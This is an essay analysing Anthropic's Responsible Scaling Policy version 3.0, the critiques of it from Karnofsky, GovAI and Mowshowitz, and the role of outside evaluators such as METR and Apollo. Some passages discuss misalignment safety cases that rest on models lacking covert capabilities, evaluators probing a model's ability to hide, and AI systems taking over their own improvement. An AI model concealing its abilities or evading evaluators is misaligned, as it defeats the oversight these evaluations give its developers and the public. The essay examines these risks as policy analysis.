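In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic admitted that the levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial it supported took so long that stronger models were available by the end. Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk itself, it had little to persuade others with.

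The higher levels were also a problem because, according to a RAND report Anthropic cited, protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its advice to the whole industry. The advice still includes capability thresholds, but instead of adopting a fixed list of safeguards, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to follow this advice for known weapons and misaligned systems. For novel weapons and automated research, it lists planned work but does not say that it expects to meet the full standard.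 It also says that it "cannot commit" to following the advice as a whole on its own.

A written argument can account for a model's uneven capabilities better than a single capability level can. Anthropic's policy allows an early argument about sabotage to rely heavily on what a model can't do. The company's August 2026 report presents its case on misalignment as numbered claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its list of limitations includes the possibility that this claim is wrong. Readers can see which of the model's weaknesses the case depends on, and evaluators can retest that weakness in the next model.

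The disadvantage is that an uneven model nearly always has some weakness its developer can cite, even if retries or outside help could overcome it. Unless the developer has to address those possibilities, it can write a persuasive argument about almost any model.

#### The defence and the criticism

Karnofsky defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as correcting design flaws, not responding to sudden danger. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause alone, with little obvious benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that models were below those thresholds, but did not believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

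Karnofsky also thinks companies work hardest towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic built strong filters against biological misuse partly because everyone in the company knew its leaders had publicly promised them. It prepared less urgently for the next safety level because the goals seemed out of reach. Version 3.0 therefore introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. Missing a goal would embarrass the company but not stop it from training or releasing models.

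The reviewers at GovAI disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but came to view it more favourably. They reasoned that if Anthropic had kept the commitment, it could have either fallen behind or used an escape clause that let it relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. They preferred an open change to a promise that the company would probably not keep. But they also feared that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and complained that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework". They suggested firmer promises that the company could keep by itself, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain level.

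Mowshowitz was much more critical. The first of two posts called *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* covered the promises Anthropic had abandoned, including one not to proceed when it would be dangerous. Mowshowitz wrote that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. A commenter on Karnofsky's post reported that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

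Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what counts as a promise. The old policy allowed revisions and contained the escape clause, so Anthropic did not violate its text by changing it. But Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and GovAI faults the company for failing to correct that impression. People who relied on what staff told them still have a fair complaint.

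In his second post, Mowshowitz judged version 3.0 as if it were a new document. He objected that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. He also pointed out that a Risk Report does not block the release of a model. Karnofsky considers this an advantage, since staff can describe a danger candidly when their conclusion doesn't automatically stop the company's work. Mowshowitz agreed that it makes honesty easier, but wanted the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as the chief executive, to approve any substantial increase in capability. Anthropic requires approval from the board and the Trust only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

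The policy is also least specific about the situation Mowshowitz considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weak protections. Anthropic promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead, and to match its competitors if all of them have strong protections, but neither promise applies in this situation.

### Decisions by outsiders

Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good safety argument. Its policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must provide safety arguments and which arguments are adequate. Karnofsky compares this to drug regulation, in which a company has some freedom in how it makes its case but a regulator decides whether to accept it.

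So far, outside reviewers have gained more access than authority. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither. In November, METR saw far more data for its assessment of research speed. It was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on evidence that Anthropic had redacted.

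Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and question staff. This could be especially useful for uneven models, because an evaluator inside the company can see which tasks researchers hand to a model and which they still do themselves, and so find out whether the model's weaknesses slow their work.

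Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims. If a developer argued that its model was excellent at hacking but too poor at hiding to cause a catastrophe, evaluators would concentrate on the model's ability to hide, including with better tools and repeated attempts. They would not average the results with its hacking scores.

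Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. METR's reviewers, for example, had no power to declare that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research, and Anthropic made that decision itself.

The evaluators' independence is another difficulty. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic pays Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Many of the nonprofits with the right expertise have social ties to Anthropic's staff, some of whom could become major donors.

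Giving outsiders the final decision carries risks of its own. Karnofsky notes that a company would struggle to answer an unreasonable review if its defence depends on confidential details. Mowshowitz does not trust developers to grade themselves, but he accepts that a government with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it to pressure companies for other reasons. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

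### Precise wording or trusted judgement

Outsiders can hold a developer to a precise threshold, but an uneven model can be dangerous without meeting the threshold as written, like the hypothetical model that could attack only one widely used operating system. A model could also meet every condition of OpenAI's zero-day route and add little danger, if attackers could already find the same flaws themselves.

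Precise thresholds have also brought less certainty than their supporters might hope. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in progress is about as exact as a threshold can be, yet METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Better wording could not have resolved that variation, though it would have settled some of the dispute over OpenAI's Critical level.

Flexible standards can cover a capability profile that nobody foresaw. Anthropic showed this when it held back Mythos Preview although it had no cyber threshold, and again on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause came nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which counts against the prediction that the company would show less restraint without the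 commitment. However, the pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

A flexible standard therefore depends on the judgement of whoever applies it. Risk estimates, threat scenarios and safety arguments all require more judgement than test scores do, so it is more important that someone other than the developer can reject the result. Until outsiders have that power, an imprecise threshold with a rule that safeguards apply when there is doubt offers better protection than a safety argument that the developer assesses itself. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

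The same history supports part of Karnofsky's case. The rule worked when it required filters and better security, which Anthropic could manage. At the higher levels it might have required the company to stop while its competitors continued, but Anthropic dropped the rule before any model triggered such a requirement.
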